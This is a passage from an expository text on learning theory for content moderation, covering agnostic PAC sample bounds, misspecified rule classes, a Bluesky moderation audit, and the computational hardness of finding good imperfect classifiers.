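The company can also group posts whose recorded features are the same. Any classifier has to give every post in a group the same label, so it gets at least the minority wrong. Without recorded addresses, K2 and K5 posts form one group. In 10,000 posts, that group has about 300 harmful posts and 8,000 harmless ones, so every possible rule makes at least about 300 mistakes. The earlier lower bound also applies, with the class of all classifiers on those features in place of the conjunctions, and gives a Bayes error of at least 1.8%. Relabelling the group then shows whether the opposite labels come from noise or from a missing feature.

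The check needs repeated feature combinations, and with many features there may be none. Thirty yes/no features allow over a billion combinations. If all were equally common, 10,000 posts would usually contain no two alike, and the company would find no contradictions even if the labels were random. Kumar and Kargaran construct an example of this kind, in which small samples can be fitted exactly even though the labels are unrelated to the features. The company could compare similar posts instead, but this assumes that similar posts should have similar labels, which can be false because a single word can turn a joke into a threat.

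### Trying a richer class

A direct test for a weak rule language is to fit a stronger one. A richer class that includes the old one never has a higher smallest training error, so the company has to compare the fitted rules on posts that neither has seen. With enough data, and with an "or" of two conjunctions as the richer class, the checks would give these results on the three versions of the platform:

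| Version | Moderators disagree | Error forced by identical features | Held-out error, two conjunctions | L*, one conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Moderators split over K3 | 1.5% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Home addresses not on record | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A clear improvement on held-out posts is good evidence that the old class was too weak, but a lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that it was adequate, because the company may have added the wrong rules. Suppose it had added rules that count how many of the four features a post has. K2 and K4 posts both have exactly one, so no counting rule can separate them, and the lowest error in the enlarged class would still be 3%.

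The richer class may also contain a good rule that the learner fails to find. With 20 training posts, there is a 54% chance that none discloses an address, in which case the learner has no reason to use the "or". Kumar and Kargaran met a similar problem with bicycle rental data. They showed that each of the 54 classes of predictors they examined contained a predictor accurate enough for their purpose on those data. In 39 of the classes, however, neither of the two predictors they had fitted was accurate enough, so judging the classes by the fitted predictors would have meant wrongly rejecting most of them.

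### Sorting the remaining errors

A reviewer who reads the posts that the best conjunctions mislabel may notice something they have in common, for example that they all disclose an address.

Errors on real data follow less clear patterns. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a language-model classifier on 20,000 news-site comments and tested it on 4,000. It was 94% accurate overall, but it missed 120 comments, 38% of all the toxic comments in the test set, and raised 118 false alarms. The missed comments were often indirectly toxic, while the false alarms tended to contain political or emotional wording.

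These groups suggest what to investigate, but they don't establish what went wrong. The classifier may be unable to represent indirect insults, or it may have been trained on too few of them in one pass over a fairly small training set. Some labels are also doubtful because they come from cutting a continuous toxicity score at 0.5. A reviewer can find a pattern in almost any set of errors, so the company should test a suspected pattern on new posts.

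Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a more disciplined comparison, in which the reviewer takes a case where a rule worked and a similar one where it failed, and looks for the single variable that changed. For example, a service desk may tell staff to show empathy before they discuss solutions. This works until a customer just wants to know the amount of a refund. The missing variable is what the customer needs. Li and Zhao then ask whether the known variables can explain the failure. If they can, the organisation adjusts a threshold or a condition. Otherwise, it adds a variable.

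Applying this comparison to a K2 and a K5 post identifies the home address as the relevant variable. If the software doesn't record addresses, the company needs to add them as a feature. The original platform already records addresses, but no single conjunction can use them properly, so the company has to change how rules may combine features. Li and Zhao present a conceptual framework without an experiment, so it is unknown how reliably reviewers would find the right variable.

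### The Bluesky audit

Unusually for a social network, Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can check them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's default moderation service put on posts in 2025. They then judged by hand 1,000 posts that carried a harm label and 1,000 drawn at random from the whole network. Two of the researchers read each post. They agreed on 91% of posts, and a third researcher settled the rest.

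They judged 83.7% of the labelled posts to be harmful, a precision of 0.837. In the random sample they found 27 harmful posts, and the service had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 0.222.

The precision and recall figures are both less exact than they look. The labelled sample contained about the same number of posts from each of nine categories, although pornography accounts for most of the labels the service applies. Precision ranged from 100% for pornography to 51% for rudeness. Weighting each category's precision by how often the service uses that label would give an overall precision of about 95%. The recall estimate is based on 27 posts, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%.

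Annotators' errors matter more for recall. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the bias from treating imperfect human judgments as the truth. In this setting, a share θ of posts is harmful, and annotators recognise a harmful post with probability s and wrongly flag a harmless one with probability α. They therefore mark a share sθ + α(1 − θ) of posts as harmful. If α is 1%, about 10 of the 27 posts would be false alarms. If the service had rightly left all 10 alone, its recall would be 35%.

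Singh and colleagues also examined why the service misses posts. Of the 27 harmful posts, 17 belonged to categories that human moderators handle, and the service had labelled none of them. Moderators mostly look at posts that users report, so we can learn little about any written rule from these misses. The other 10 belonged to automated categories, and the service caught 6.

In the automated part, a commercial image classifier, Hive AI, gives each image 128 scores, and a rule engine called Automod compares 16 of them with fixed thresholds. For instance, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label. To find more missed posts, the researchers took 336 labelled image posts and retrieved the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran the public version of Automod on the retrieved posts, read the 289 that it didn't flag, and judged 36 of those harmful.

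For 22 of the 36, a score that Automod uses was close to but below its threshold. For the other 14, none of those scores was close, but Hive AI gave a score of 0.80 or more to something Automod has no rule for, such as cleavage or a generally suggestive pose.

"Close" is defined loosely here. It includes any score from 0.55 up to the threshold, and for self-harm the median gap was 0.21. Lower thresholds would catch some of these posts but would also flag harmless ones, and the audit doesn't measure how many, so we don't know whether other thresholds would have a lower true error. If they would, the rule language is adequate and Bluesky chose a poor rule from it. Otherwise, the classifier's scores may carry too little information, or the rules may combine them too crudely.

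The 14 posts without a rule look like a clearer case of a weak language only if the class is limited to rules that use Automod's 16 scores. No threshold on those scores will catch these posts, but someone could write the missing rule in the same form if Automod may use all 128. Bluesky may also have left the rule out on purpose because it doesn't regard cleavage as harmful. The two annotators' agreement on the 289 posts was only moderately better than chance, with a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

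The researchers chose the 36 posts for their resemblance to posts already labelled, so they are not a random sample of what the service misses. An unfamiliar kind of harm had little chance of being included, and the split of 22 to 14 may not hold for other missed posts. The public rules date from 2024 and may differ from those now in use, although they flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts. To find the cause, Bluesky's own moderators would have to judge the 36 posts again. Someone would then have to fit new thresholds, first on the 16 scores and then on all 128, and compare the errors on a fresh random sample.

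## Stating the guarantee relative to the best available rule

A company that has found that no conjunction fits its moderators' judgments may still use one, because conjunctions are easy to read and a richer language may need more labels. It needs the agnostic guarantee that the learned rule's true error is within ε of L*, the true error of the best conjunction. The number of labels this takes depends on L*.

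### From one rule to all of them

The lower bound on L* used Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule, h*, which doesn't depend on the sample. Because the learned rule does, the usual approach is to show that training error is close to true error for every rule in the class at once, which theorists call uniform convergence.

Krishnamurthy (2017) uses Hoeffding's inequality in this way in his lecture notes. For one rule and n posts, the training error differs from the true error by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Adding up these probabilities over the class gives

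P(some rule is off by more than t) ≤ 2|H| e^(−2nt²).

Suppose no rule is off by more than t. The true error of the learned rule is then at most its training error plus t. Its training error is no higher than that of h*, because ERM chose the minimum, and the training error of h* is at most L* + t. So the learned rule has a true error of at most L* + 2t. Setting t = ε/2 and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

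For 82 rules, an excess error of 2 points and 95% confidence, the logarithm in the bound is 8.1 and the required sample size is about 40,500 labels. With that many labels, the learned rule's training error is also within one point of its true error.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the labels come from. It does assume that the posts are drawn independently from the population on which the company will use the rule, and that the software finds the rule with the fewest mistakes.

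For infinite classes, the VC dimension d again replaces the count of rules. According to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026), ERM needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels, and no learner can improve on that order for every population.

### Why mistakes are so expensive to compare

Elimination needed 371 labels for an error of 2% when some conjunction was right. The agnostic figure is about 109 times as large. *Noise in Classification* (2020) puts the worst-case difference at a factor of about 1/ε, which is 50 here, and the rest comes from constants. With n labels, ε falls like 1/n in the realizable case and like 1/√n in the agnostic one, so to halve ε the company needs twice as many labels in the first case and four times as many in the second.

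The learner can reject a rule after a single mistake when a correct rule exists, and a rule with an error of 2% makes a mistake about once every 50 posts on average. If every rule makes mistakes, the learner has to decide which of two rules makes fewer, using counts that both vary by chance from sample to sample.

An example with two rules shows that a cleverer learner can't avoid this. Suppose every post looks the same to the software and a post is harmful with probability either 51% or 49%. The only sensible answers are "always harmful" and "never harmful", and the wrong one has an error rate 2 points higher. Choosing between them is like working out which way a coin is biased. Over n tosses, the bias shifts the number of heads by n/100, while chance moves it by about √n/2. The best possible method, a majority vote, needs about 6,800 tosses to be right 95% of the time. Both answers are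 among the platform's 82 rules, so no learner can guarantee an excess below 2 points on every population with many fewer labels than that.

This argument can also work when moderators agree, as they do on the original platform. Suppose there are so many different posts that the same one hardly ever appears twice in a sample, and one toss of the biased coin permanently fixes each post's label. Every post then has one correct label, but the sample looks just as it did before. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study this kind of case, where a fixed target outside the class determines the labels. They report that the 1/ε² remains whenever the class has infinite diameter, meaning that there is no limit to the number of inputs on which two of its rules can differ.

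When the diameter K is finite, a learner can do better by running ERM and then overriding the resulting rule with the memorised label on every training input. Ben-David and colleagues show that the number of labels needed then grows like K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring the VC dimension, the confidence and logarithmic factors. On the platform K is 16, the number of feature combinations. A memorising learner labels K2 posts correctly once it has seen one, which takes at most about 100 posts with 95% probability. Its error can fall below L* because its classifier is no longer a conjunction. With 30 features, K is about a billion, and memorising saves labels only when the company wants an excess error below about 0.3%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

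### When the best rule is nearly right

L* is 49% in the coin example and 3% on the platform. The Hoeffding bound does not depend on L*, even though the training error of a rule that errs on 3% of posts fluctuates much less than that of a rule that errs on half of them.

To use this, compare a bad rule with h* only on posts that exactly one of them gets wrong. Let a be the probability that the bad rule alone is wrong, and b the probability that h* alone is wrong. The difference a − b is the bad rule's excess error, which is above ε, and b can't exceed L*. ERM can return the bad rule only if h* alone is wrong at least as often in the sample as the bad rule alone. A Chernoff bound, the exponential version of the fluctuation argument, limits the probability of this to

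e^(−n(√a − √b)²).

The bound is weakest when b = L* and a = L* + ε. Adding up over the class gives a sufficient number of labels:

n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / (√(L* + ε) − √L*)².

For the 82 rules, with ε at 2% and 95% confidence, the results are these:

| L* | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|
| 0% | 371 |
| 1% | 1,400 |
| 3% | 2,900 |
| 10% | 8,100 |
| 49% | 37,000 |

The first row matches the figure for a correct rule, and the last is close to the Hoeffding figure. The company runs the same ERM in every case and doesn't need to know L*. To plan how many labels to collect, it can use an upper bound on L* from held-out posts.

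Solved for the excess error, the formula gives at most

2√(L* ln(|H|/δ)/n) + ln(|H|/δ)/n.

For classes with VC dimension d, the best order that any learner can achieve has the same shape:

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

Only the 1/n term is left if L* is zero, and the square root dominates if L* is large. When L* is small but positive, the two terms are equal at n = (d + ln(1/δ))/L*, which is about 230 labels on the platform, though the exact number depends on constants that the formula omits. Up to roughly that point, a company learns about as fast as if one of its conjunctions were right. After that, each halving of the excess error takes four times as many labels.

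Weakening the guarantee slightly improves its 1/√n term to 1/n. In *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) give the example of a spam filter whose best available rule disagrees with the user on 1% of messages. They argue that "at most 1.1%, plus a term of order 1/n" is far more useful than "at most 1%, plus a term of order 1/√n". In general, the weaker guarantee bounds the learner's error rate by (1 + λ)L* plus a term of order 1/n, where L* is the error rate of the best available rule and λ > 0 is fixed. The 1/n term scales with 1/λ. Devale and colleagues attribute the 1/√n rate entirely to requiring a factor of exactly 1 in front of L*.

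The extra error allowed by the relaxation is small only when L* is small. If L* is 30% and λ is 0.1, the learner's error rate may be 3 percentage points higher than the best rule's, however many labels it gets.

### Learners that may leave the class

For infinite classes, ERM doesn't quite reach the best order. Hanneke and colleagues give its excess error as

√(L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n

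up to a constant, so the part that depends on d is larger by a factor of √ln(1/L*) under the root. They also prove that the factor isn't specific to ERM. For every proper learner, meaning one that must return a rule from the class, there are problems on which it pays this factor.

Their construction uses a constant target outside the class. As a content moderation example, suppose every post is harmless, and posts come in 33 kinds of nearly equal frequency. Each available rule flags exactly one kind, so the correct rule, which flags nothing, is not in the class. Every rule errs only on the kind it flags, so the best rule flags the rarest kind, and its error rate, L*, is about 3%.

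A proper learner has to find the rarest kind from the counts in its sample. One kind is slightly rarer than the rest, but some of the other 32 will have unusually low counts by chance. The lowest of these counts falls below its average by on the order of √ln(33) standard deviations, and the gap grows with the number of ordinary kinds. This gap is the source of the √ln(1/L*). In the general construction there are about d/L* kinds, and each rule must flag d of them. An improper learner, which may return any classifier, can answer "never harmful" and make no mistakes.

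The loss is modest. The factor is 1.9 at an L* of 3%, which corresponds to about 3.5 times as many labels, and 2.6 at an L* of 0.1%. These figures are for the worst classes, and for the 82 conjunctions the earlier table already gives a bound without the factor.

When labels are a fixed function of the features, the gap can be much wider. *The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) describes classes for which some learner needs about d/ε labels, while every proper learner needs on the order of d/ε².

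The improper learner that Hanneke and colleagues propose searches for pairs of nearly optimal rules that disagree on many posts. Exactly one rule in a pair is wrong on each post where they disagree, so those posts account for much of the pair's combined error, and the posts where they agree are easier than the population as a whole. The learner repeats the search on those easier posts, then fits one rule to the posts on which every pair agrees and another to the rest. This removes the factor from the square root but multiplies the 1/n term by ln^5(n/d). For d = 4 and a million labels, that term exceeds 1 even if the hidden constant is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. As a safeguard, the learner also runs plain ERM and keeps whichever classifier does better on held-out posts.

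Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed the extra logarithms. Their learner matches the lower bound for every value of L*, up to a constant. It works by predicting one hidden label at a time. The 2^n possible labellings of n posts form the corners of a cube, and hiding one label leaves two neighbouring corners between which the learner must choose. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that it can fix all these choices in advance so that, whatever the true labels are, hiding each label in turn produces at most

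k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

mistakes, where k is the fewest mistakes that any rule in the class makes on the sample. An earlier construction of this type multiplied k by 15, which is useless for competing with L* itself. The learner then averages predictors trained on growing portions of the sample and rounds the average to a label.

The constant in the final bound is 2 × 10^8. For the platform, with d = 4, an L* of 3% and 95% confidence, the bound on the true error falls below 100% only after about 14 quadrillion labels. ERM's excess error is provably at most 2 points after 2,900 labels. The theorem answers the open question of how the necessary number of labels grows with d, δ and L*, but its constant is too large for planning a labelling budget. The large constant may come from the proof more than from the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm performs badly on real data,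 but it also gives the company no reason to replace ERM.

### Conditions that bring back the fast rate

Learning can be fast even when L* is large, provided that any rule that differs a lot from h* is also clearly worse. Let D be the probability that a rule and h* give different labels. The Bernstein condition requires that, for every rule in the class,

D ≤ B × (excess error)^β

for some constant B and some β between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the exponent in the Chernoff bound is at least nε/(2B), so 2B ln(|H|/δ)/ε labels are enough and the 1/n rate is back. For smaller β the rate is about n^(−1/(2−β)), which becomes 1/√n at β = 0.

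The standard reason to expect such a condition is limited noise. Suppose moderators mislabel a random quarter of all posts, and h* gives the more likely label to every post. Wherever another rule disagrees with h*, it is wrong 75% of the time and h* 25% of the time. Its excess error is then half of D, so the condition holds with B = 2 and β = 1. This is Massart noise, in which one label is always more likely than the other by at least a fixed margin. Tsybakov's milder condition allows some posts to have two nearly equally likely labels but limits how many, and it leads to values of β between 0 and 1. Hanneke derived an excess-error guarantee for general VC classes under Tsybakov's condition.

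Both arguments require h* to give the best answer on every disputed post. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the Massart and Tsybakov models assume a labelling rule inside the class. If the class is misspecified, h* is right about some kinds of post and wrong about others, and a competing rule may have the opposite strengths.

On the platform, h* and the rule "d" disagree about K1 and K2 posts, which make up 9% of the total, and "d" has an excess error of 3 points. This gives B = 3, and no other rule requires a larger value. Suppose instead that K2 posts made up 5.9% of the platform rather than 3%, with K5's share smaller by the same amount. The two rules would then disagree about 11.9% of posts, but their errors would differ by only 0.1 points, so B would be 119. The moderators would be as consistent as before and the labels would have no noise, so low noise doesn't justify the condition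 once the target is outside the class.

The company can't easily check the condition from data either, since it concerns the gaps between the best rule and the next-best rules. The company would need about 320,000 labels to establish with 95% confidence that K1 posts outnumber K2 posts in the altered population. Choosing the wrong rule would add only 0.1 points to the overall error, but the software would then catch every disclosed address and miss every plain threat, instead of the reverse.

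### Rates for one fixed population

The lower bounds describe the worst population for each sample size, and that population changes as the sample grows. With more tosses, for example, the hard coin has a smaller bias. But a company has only one population, and on the original platform the probability that ERM returns a conjunction outside the four best is about 5% after 300 labels and less than 0.1% after 1,000.

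Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, worked out which rates are possible when the constants may depend on the population. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, had already done this for ERM, assuming ties are broken in the least favourable way.

| Class | Worst population for each n | ERM, fixed population | Best learner, fixed population |
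|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/√n | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | 1/√n | faster than 1/√n | nearly exponential, or faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VC dimension | no convergence | arbitrarily slow | nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow |

The entries in the last column depend on how long an opponent could keep the learner guessing. A class has an infinite Littlestone tree if there is an endless tree of yes/no questions in which every finite run of answers fits some rule in the class. Without such a tree, the nearly exponential rate is possible. An infinite VCL tree is a stronger version in which the number of questions grows at each step and every combination of answers fits some rule. If the class has an infinite VCL tree, no rate is guaranteed, although the learner's excess error still tends to zero for each population.

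The last two columns differ for rules of the form "flag if the count is at least t", where t is a whole number. Once a count is labeled "harmful", only finitely many values of t remain possible, so no endless tree exists and some learner's excess error falls at a nearly exponential rate. For ERM, Hanneke and Xu can guarantee only that the excess error falls faster than 1/√n.

The exponential rate for finite classes is less useful to a company than it sounds, because its constants depend on facts about the population that the company doesn't know. If K2 posts make up 5.9% of the platform, ERM over the same 82 rules needs about 320,000 labels instead of 300 to find the best rule with 95% probability.

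Devale and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the constants may depend on which posts occur but must hold for every way of labelling them. This case fits an email provider that has a large archive and decides later what to filter. Knowing the archive does not help, and a class of only two rules is enough to force the 1/√n rate. If the learner only has to compete with (1 + λ)L*, finite classes regain the exponential rate.

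### Missed harm and false alarms

None of these results reduces L*. After 2,900 labels the company can be confident that its rule has a true error of at most 5%, and on this platform only the four best conjunctions are that accurate. All four miss every post that discloses an address, and these posts make up a third of all harmful posts.

The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. If K1 and K2 posts were ten times less common, "never harmful" would have a true error of 0.9% and the best conjunction 0.3%. A guarantee with ε at 1 point would then allow a rule that flags nothing. Harmful posts can be nearly this rare on real platforms. In the Bluesky audit, Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random posts harmful, so a service that never labelled anything would have been right about 97.3% of them.

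One response is to count a missed harmful post as several mistakes. On the original platform, the best rule stays the same until a miss counts as much as 29 false alarms. Above that weight, the best rule becomes "not q", which misses no harmful posts but flags 96% of all posts.

Another response is to treat the two kinds of error separately. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the learner minimises one error rate while keeping the other below a cap α. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, mention disease and malware detection as applications. For the platform, the learner would minimise the share of harmful posts missed while flagging at most, say, 5% of harmless posts. The guarantee compares the learned rule with the best rule among those in the class that meet the cap.

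With a 5% cap on false alarms, the best conjunction still misses a third of harmful posts. The same is true under any cap below 95.6%, because only "not q" and "always harmful" catch both kinds of harm. If the company instead allows at most 10% of harmful posts to slip through, it must accept false alarms on at least 95.6% of harmless ones. Separate limits can't make up for a weak rule language, but they do express its failures as rates of missed harm and false alarms, which a moderation team can judge.

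Kalan and Kpotufe show that the learning rate depends on the shape of the class. The rate is √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, if the class contains two rules that each flag a post the other doesn't and that both leave the same third post unflagged. The rules "v and a and not q" and "d" meet this condition with K1, K2 and K5 posts. For classes without such a pair, the rate is d/n or better. One example is the class of rules that apply different thresholds to a single score, since a stricter rule always flags a subset of what a looser one flags.

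Here n counts only harmful posts. By the Hoeffding calculation, about 40,500 of them are needed to get a missed-harm rate within 2 points of the best. Harmful posts are 9% of the platform, so moderators who label random posts would have to read about 450,000. The company can meet the cap exactly only if it knows the population of harmless posts. If it has only a sample, it must allow some slack above α.

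Even a strict limit on missed harm applies only to the average over all harmful posts. If posts disclosing addresses made up 5% of harmful posts, a rule could miss every one of them and still stay within a limit of 10%. A separate limit for these posts would prevent this, but the company would first have to recognise them as a distinct kind of harm and collect enough labelled examples to measure how many the rule misses.

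## Finding a good imperfect rule in reasonable time

The bounds on the number of labels apply when the software finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training posts. On the platform, it can try all 82 rules. With 30 features there are 206 trillion conjunctions, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would take about six and a half years. With 60 features it would take more than a quadrillion years. The number of labels needed grows much more slowly. If L* is 3% and the company wants an excess error of at most 2 points, it needs about 14,200 labels for 30 features and 27,100 for 60. So a company can have enough data to identify a good conjunction but no practical way to find it.

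### Fitting every post and fitting most posts

When some conjunction fits all the posts, the software doesn't have to try every rule. It can build the rule in the specific boundary S directly from the harmful posts, which takes a few million steps for 60 features and 27,100 posts.

Halfspaces are just as manageable. A halfspace adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Every conjunction is a halfspace. For example, "v and a and not q" flags a post when v + a − q is at least 2, where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. To fit a halfspace, we treat the weights and the threshold as unknowns, and each post gives one inequality. A K1 post, for instance, requires the weights of v and a to add up to at least the threshold. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds values that satisfy all the inequalities whenever such values exist.

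If no rule fits all the posts, the software also has to work out which ones to ignore. Fitting a rule to the rest is then easy. But with 27,100 posts and an error of 3%, it would have to find the right 813, and there are far too many possible sets of that size to try them all.

### The hardness theorem

Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2009) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a 1/2 + ε fraction of the examples correctly, even when some conjunction labels a 1 − ε fraction correctly.

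An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for a large family of famous problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithms exist. If they are right, then with ε at 1%, some conjunction may classify 99% of the posts correctly, yet no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a halfspace that classifies even 51% correctly. One of the two rules "always harmful" and "never harmful" will always classify at least half of them correctly.

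The proof starts from Label Cover, a puzzle about assigning labels to the points of a network so that as many connections as possible are consistent. Feldman and colleagues turn each puzzle into a set of examples, with a block of yes/no features for every point. A solution picks one feature from each block, and the "or" of those features classifies almost all the examples correctly. (Swapping the positive and negative labels turns the "or" into an "and".) The positive and negative examples have the same first four moments, which are averages of products of up to four features, so a halfspace that spreads its weight over many features can't distinguish them. If a halfspace instead relies on a few heavily weighted features, those features reveal part of a solution. An algorithm that reliably beat guessing would therefore solve Label Cover.

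The 51% limit matters on the platform if the company weights each harmful post about ten times as heavily as a harmless one, so that the two groups count equally. "Never harmful" then scores 50%, even though it is right about 91% of posts when every post has the same weight.

The theorem is about the worst possible samples. Feldman and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can learn conjunctions and halfspaces when the wrong labels are random, but the best conjunction's mistakes on the platform aren't random, because they all fall on K2 posts. Efficient algorithms also exist for some well-behaved populations, if the user fixes the excess error in advance. The theorem covers only learners that return a halfspace, but Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010) proved in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* that beating guessing remains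 NP-hard if the learner may also use products of two features, even when some halfspace is right about a 1 − ε share of the examples.

Finding a good rule can also be computationally hard when the goal isn't accuracy. In *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) study platform users who alter their posts to follow a harmful trend without being filtered. They prove that it is NP-hard to find the linear filter that discourages the most alteration while removing at most a set share of posts.

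### Learners that may return any classifier

An improper learner might avoid the problem by returning something other than a halfspace. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain why the usual proofs don't rule this out. Those proofs show that it is hard to distinguish samples that some rule in the class fits from samples that no rule in the class fits. An improper learner may fit both kinds, so we can't tell from its success which kind it received. They instead use samples with coin-toss labels as the second kind. No classifier of any form can predict a fresh coin toss, so if a learner clearly beats 50% on held-out examples, the labels aren't random.

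Daniely (2016), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, applied this method to halfspaces, using an assumption about random K-XOR formulas. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each requiring either an odd or an even number of K chosen yes/no variables to be true. In a long random list, no assignment of the variables satisfies much more than half of the equations. Daniely assumes that, for lists up to a certain length, no efficient algorithm can tell a random list from one in which some assignment satisfies all but a small fixed share. Under this assumption, no efficient learner, whatever kind of rule it returns, can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c for any constant c, where n is the number of features. This holds even if some halfspace has an error below 0.1%, or any other fixed positive level.

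The assumption is plausible but unproven. If some assignment satisfies every equation, eliminating variables finds it, just as linear programming finds a halfspace that makes no errors when one exists. When a small share of the equations is wrong, the best algorithms Daniely knew of need on the order of n^(K/2) equations, and he cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms can't succeed with fewer. But the 2014 paper relied on a broader assumption about random puzzles, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted about a year later. Daniely called that earlier assumption speculative and replaced it with one about a single, much-studied problem.

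### Replacing the count of mistakes

Most software for fitting halfspaces minimises a convex surrogate loss instead of the number of mistakes. A convex loss has no false minima, so small downhill steps lead to its lowest value. One example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f), where y is +1 for harmful posts and −1 for harmless ones, and f is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The loss is zero when a post is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly as the post moves in the wrong direction.

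Suppose the software records only the number of violent words in each post, x, and the platform has these posts:

| Kind | Violent words | Share of posts | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | 0 | 90% | harmless |
| Short threat | 1 | 9% | harmful |
| Song lyrics | 20 | 1% | harmless |

The best linear rule flags every post with at least one violent word. It is wrong only about the lyrics, so L* is 1%. With f = wx + b, the average hinge loss is

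0.90 max(0, 1 + b) + 0.09 max(0, 1 − w − b) + 0.01 max(0, 1 + 20w + b).

The minimum loss is 0.18, at w = 0 and b = −1. With these values, f is −1 for every post, so the fitted rule flags nothing and has a true error of 9%, nine times L*. Any choice of w and b that flags the threats has a loss of at least 0.29, because each extra unit of w raises the loss on a lyrics post 20 times as much as it lowers it on a threat.

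More data wouldn't help, since this is the minimum for the whole population. The ratio also has no upper limit. If lyrics made up 0.1% of posts and had 100 violent words each, minimising the hinge loss would still mean flagging nothing, with 90 times the error of the best rule. Capping the count at 1 would fix both examples, because lyrics would then look like threats and threats outnumber them, but the company would have to know which feature to cap.

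The hinge loss gives only a weak guarantee. On each post it is at least as large as the number of mistakes (0 or 1), so the fitted rule's error is at most the average hinge loss of any linear rule. For f = 2x − 1, only the lyrics have a positive loss, but it is 40 per post, so the average is 0.40. This guarantees only that the fitted rule's error is at most 40%, even though L* is 1%.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) compares guarantees based on the best rule's margin error, which also counts posts that the rule classifies correctly but by too small a margin. It finds that the hinge loss gives essentially the best such guarantee of any convex loss. Other theory ties a low surrogate loss more closely to a low error, but the comparison is with the best function of any form. In the lyrics example, that function would have to be low at 0, high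 at 1 and low again at 20, and no linear function has that shape.

A convex loss can also fail when the only problem is limited label noise. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) considers learners that minimise a convex loss and then keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold. For every decreasing convex loss, there is a population on which the error among those predictions stays on the order of the highest noise rate allowed, whatever the threshold.

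### Polynomial regression

Another approach fits a polynomial in the features instead of a weighted sum. The software codes harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, then uses linear programming to find the polynomial p of degree at most k with the smallest average distance |p − label|. It flags posts on which p exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1.

This method achieves error close to L* if some polynomial of degree k is within ε of the best rule h*, on average over the population. That polynomial is then within L* + ε of the labels on average, and the fitted polynomial does at least as well, apart from sampling error. If the threshold were drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of mislabelling a post would be at most |p − label|. Averaged over the population, that chance is at most L* + ε, so at least one threshold gives an error no larger than this.

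For conjunctions, the required degree is low if all combinations of features are equally common. A list of k conditions is a polynomial of degree k. For example, "v and a and not q" is v × a × (1 − q). A list of six or more conditions holds for at most 1/64 of posts, so the constant 0 differs from it on at most 1.6% of posts. Degree 5 is therefore enough for an ε of 1.6%. With 30 features, the polynomial has 174,437 coefficients. Fitting them requires a large linear program, but this takes far less computation than searching through 206 trillion rules. It also takes more labels, and the result isn't a list that a moderator can read.

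Halfspaces take longer to learn. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, give the best known running time as n^(1/ε²), leaving out constants and logarithms in the exponent, when the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution or are uniform yes/no values. This counts as efficient because the exponent is constant for a fixed ε, but at an ε of 10 percentage points it is on the order of 100. For the Gaussian case, lower bounds show that no algorithm in a broad family can have a much smaller exponent.

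Without any assumption about the population, polynomial regression takes about 2^√n steps for conjunctions. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) reduces this to about 2^(n^(1/3)). Its algorithm learns disjunctions, which are equivalent to conjunctions after swapping labels and negating features. For posts with few features present, a low-degree polynomial is enough. If the best disjunction flags almost all posts with many features, the learner can too. Otherwise, the learner picks one of those posts and guesses that the best disjunction leaves it unflagged. If the guess is right, none of that post's features belongs in the disjunction, so the learner removes them all and starts again on a smaller problem. It has to keep trying until a whole series of guesses is right. Drawing the line between few and many features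 at about n^(2/3) makes the guessing and the polynomial regression contribute equally to the exponent of the running time, apart from logarithms.

### Settling for a multiple of L*

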